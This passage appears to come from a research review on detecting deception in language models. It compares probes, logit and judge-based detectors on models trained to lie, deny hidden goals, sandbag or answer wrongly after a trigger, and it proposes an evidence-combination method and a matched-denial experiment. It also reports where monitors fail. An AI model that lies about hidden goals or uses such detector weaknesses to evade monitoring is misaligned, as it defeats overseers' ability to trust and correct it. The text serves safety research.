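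Asking for a rating also fails when training has changed what the model reports as true. The researchers examined six models trained to answer factual questions wrongly after an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. One of them, based on Qwen2.5-72B, rated its belief in its false answers at 0.87 on average, and neither belief, commitment nor token probability separated them from its correct answers. In the other five, token probability separated false answers from correct ones with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.98. False answers can therefore show up clearly in token probabilities, but these seem more like reflexes than planned lies, since the judge classed only 11 to 25 per cent of them as deceptive.

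### Probes that look for the truth in earlier layers

A lie that can't be detected at the output layer may still be detectable at an earlier one. In 2025, Apollo Research trained a linear probe on simple facts paired with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The training text stopped a few words before the end of each fact, so the probe had to learn the effect of the instruction rather than whether the fact was true. The researchers reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the 96 per cent figure to 73.2 per cent.

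Lies that came from training were much harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw for study) and trained them to deny their hidden behaviour. The table compares those denials with lies requested by a prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
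|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still ranked the trained lies fairly well, but its threshold no longer worked. A language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, although Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

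In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims also ranked cases well but missed many of them at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC was 0.979 on the actions of Gemini agents, yet it caught 56.8 per cent of cases at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate and only 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent. The probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of Gemini's actions, so it can't have read Gemini's own representation of the truth.

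Probes also raise false alarms. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested Apollo's probe recipe on Gemma 2 9B and found that the probe flagged fiction. On one part of MASK, its AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson had instructions to protect the company but answered truthfully about the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected a departure from what the role required. A conflict score could also mistake such a departure for deception.

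Matching the probe to the type of deception improved detection. On the part of MASK that covers lying under pressure, training a probe with instructions about that kind of lying raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Across ten data sets, the general probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and choosing the best specialised probe for each data set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. An operator couldn't choose probes this way, but tests on invented scenarios suggest that knowing the type of deception in advance often helps too.

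The information a probe needs is usually present, but a probe trained in one setting may rely on the wrong direction in another. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on the target data reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and searched for another, finding between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encoded deception, depending on the model.

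More varied training data seems to help a lot. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes that read several layers, using about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. For most tests, the researchers added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score when the reply was forced to be "Yes" with its score when the reply was forced to be "No".

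On agents with a secret side task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. A more convincing test used two models that gave the same denial of the same hidden goal. One model was lying and the other was telling the truth, so nobody could tell from the text alone which one was lying. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94 per cent of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent.

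Seven of the eight model organisms came from Cooney's group, and AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight. But Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that were visible in the model's reasoning and honest denials whose reasoning looked honest, which removed the ambiguous cases. They also found that a probe detects only a belief that is active in the current conversation. They had trained one model to promote a fictional company to business customers and deny doing so. The probe caught 94 per cent of the model's denials to those customers but only 2 per cent of its denials to other users, with whom the model behaved normally.

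For one baseline, they asked the model whether the answer was truthful and compared the logits for "Yes" and "No", ignoring the earlier layers. This score had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The truth can evidently reach the output layer when the model is asked about it, even in models trained to deny it. A conflict score might therefore work better on the reply to such a question than on the lie itself.

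### Combining a truth probe with the model's statement

Suppose a model states that a bridge is safe. We treat the statement as a source that puts a mass of 0.95 on "safe" and 0.05 on the whole frame. A truth probe, which estimates what the model believes, puts 0.9 on "unsafe" and 0.1 on the frame. The conflict between them, κ, is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Dempster's rule discards this conflict and rescales the remaining masses to 0.66 for safe, 0.31 for unsafe and 0.03 for the frame. An operator who saw only those masses would conclude that the bridge is probably safe and would miss the evidence of a lie, which normalisation removed.

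Recording κ would preserve the warning, but a better frame avoids the conflict. The statement is evidence about what the model asserts, and the probe is evidence about what it believes, so the two can differ without contradicting each other. If the frame lists every pair of assertion and belief, the 0.855 goes to "asserts safe, believes unsafe", κ is zero, and normalisation discards nothing. The two sources may still not be independent, because both depend on the same activations.

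Adding an outside check, such as an inspection report, lets the operator separate lies from mistakes.

| Model asserts | Truth probe | Outside check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | honest and correct |
| safe | safe | unsafe | honest mistake |
| safe | unsafe | unsafe | lie |
| safe | unsafe | safe | attempted lie that happens to be true |

A model writing fiction would also assert things it doesn't believe, so the operator still needs to consider the context.

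Combining several deception probes can also hide a warning from one of them. Natarajan and colleagues suggest using specialised probes together but leave this to future work. Suppose a probe for concealment gives "deceptive" a probability of 0.9, while three probes for other kinds of deception each give it 0.1. Multiplying the odds leaves a probability of about 0.01, much as a single overconfident "safe" source can outweigh a warning. But a low score from a probe for forgery, for example, is little evidence against concealment. If each low score instead puts all its mass on the frame, the belief in "deceptive" stays at 0.9. Several of the probes that Natarajan and colleagues tested had correlations of 0.84 or more, so multiplying their odds would also count shared evidence more than once.

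### An experiment that would decide the matter

Comparing identical denials is a good way to test EUQ. Researchers could take two models with different hidden goals and ask each about both goals, forcing the same denial every time.

| Question, answered "No" | Model A, which invents citations | Model B, which promotes itself |
|---|---|---|
| Do you invent citations? | lie | true |
| Do you promote yourself? | true | lie |

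Each question and each model appears once with a lie and once with the truth, so a general difference between the models or the questions can't explain the result. The test needs many such pairs of goals, and it should also include honest answers given under pressure to lie, sincere mistakes and fiction.

The labels should not depend on the model's reasoning alone. For factual questions, researchers can ask the model each question repeatedly without pressure and keep only those it always answers the same way, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. For hidden goals, they can check whether the goal affects unrelated tasks. To distinguish a strategic lie from a reflex, they can tell the model that the user already knows the truth. A reflex would probably continue, while a strategic lie should change because it no longer has any purpose.

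For each answer, the researchers would compute CF, IG and κ at the denial and at the reply to "Did you respond truthfully?". They should calculate the evidence weights from feature averages over a fixed set of ordinary conversations, not over the short answer itself. They should compare these measures with token probability, stated belief, the yes–no logits, a probe, and the mismatch between a truth probe and the statement. They should choose every threshold on one set of goals and test it on another.

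With 200 lies and 200 honest denials, an uninformative score would usually have an AUROC within about 0.06 of 0.5. Checking a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent takes more data. We would expect 20 false alarms among 2,000 honest answers, but chance alone could produce 11 or 29.

If CF at the denial stays near 0.5 while the probe separates lies from honest answers, the truth is present in the model but doesn't appear as conflict at the output layer. If CF rises as much for honest answers under pressure as for lies, it detects the pressure. CF would be worth adding to a monitor only if it caught lies about new goals that the yes–no logits missed, since those logits need far less computation.
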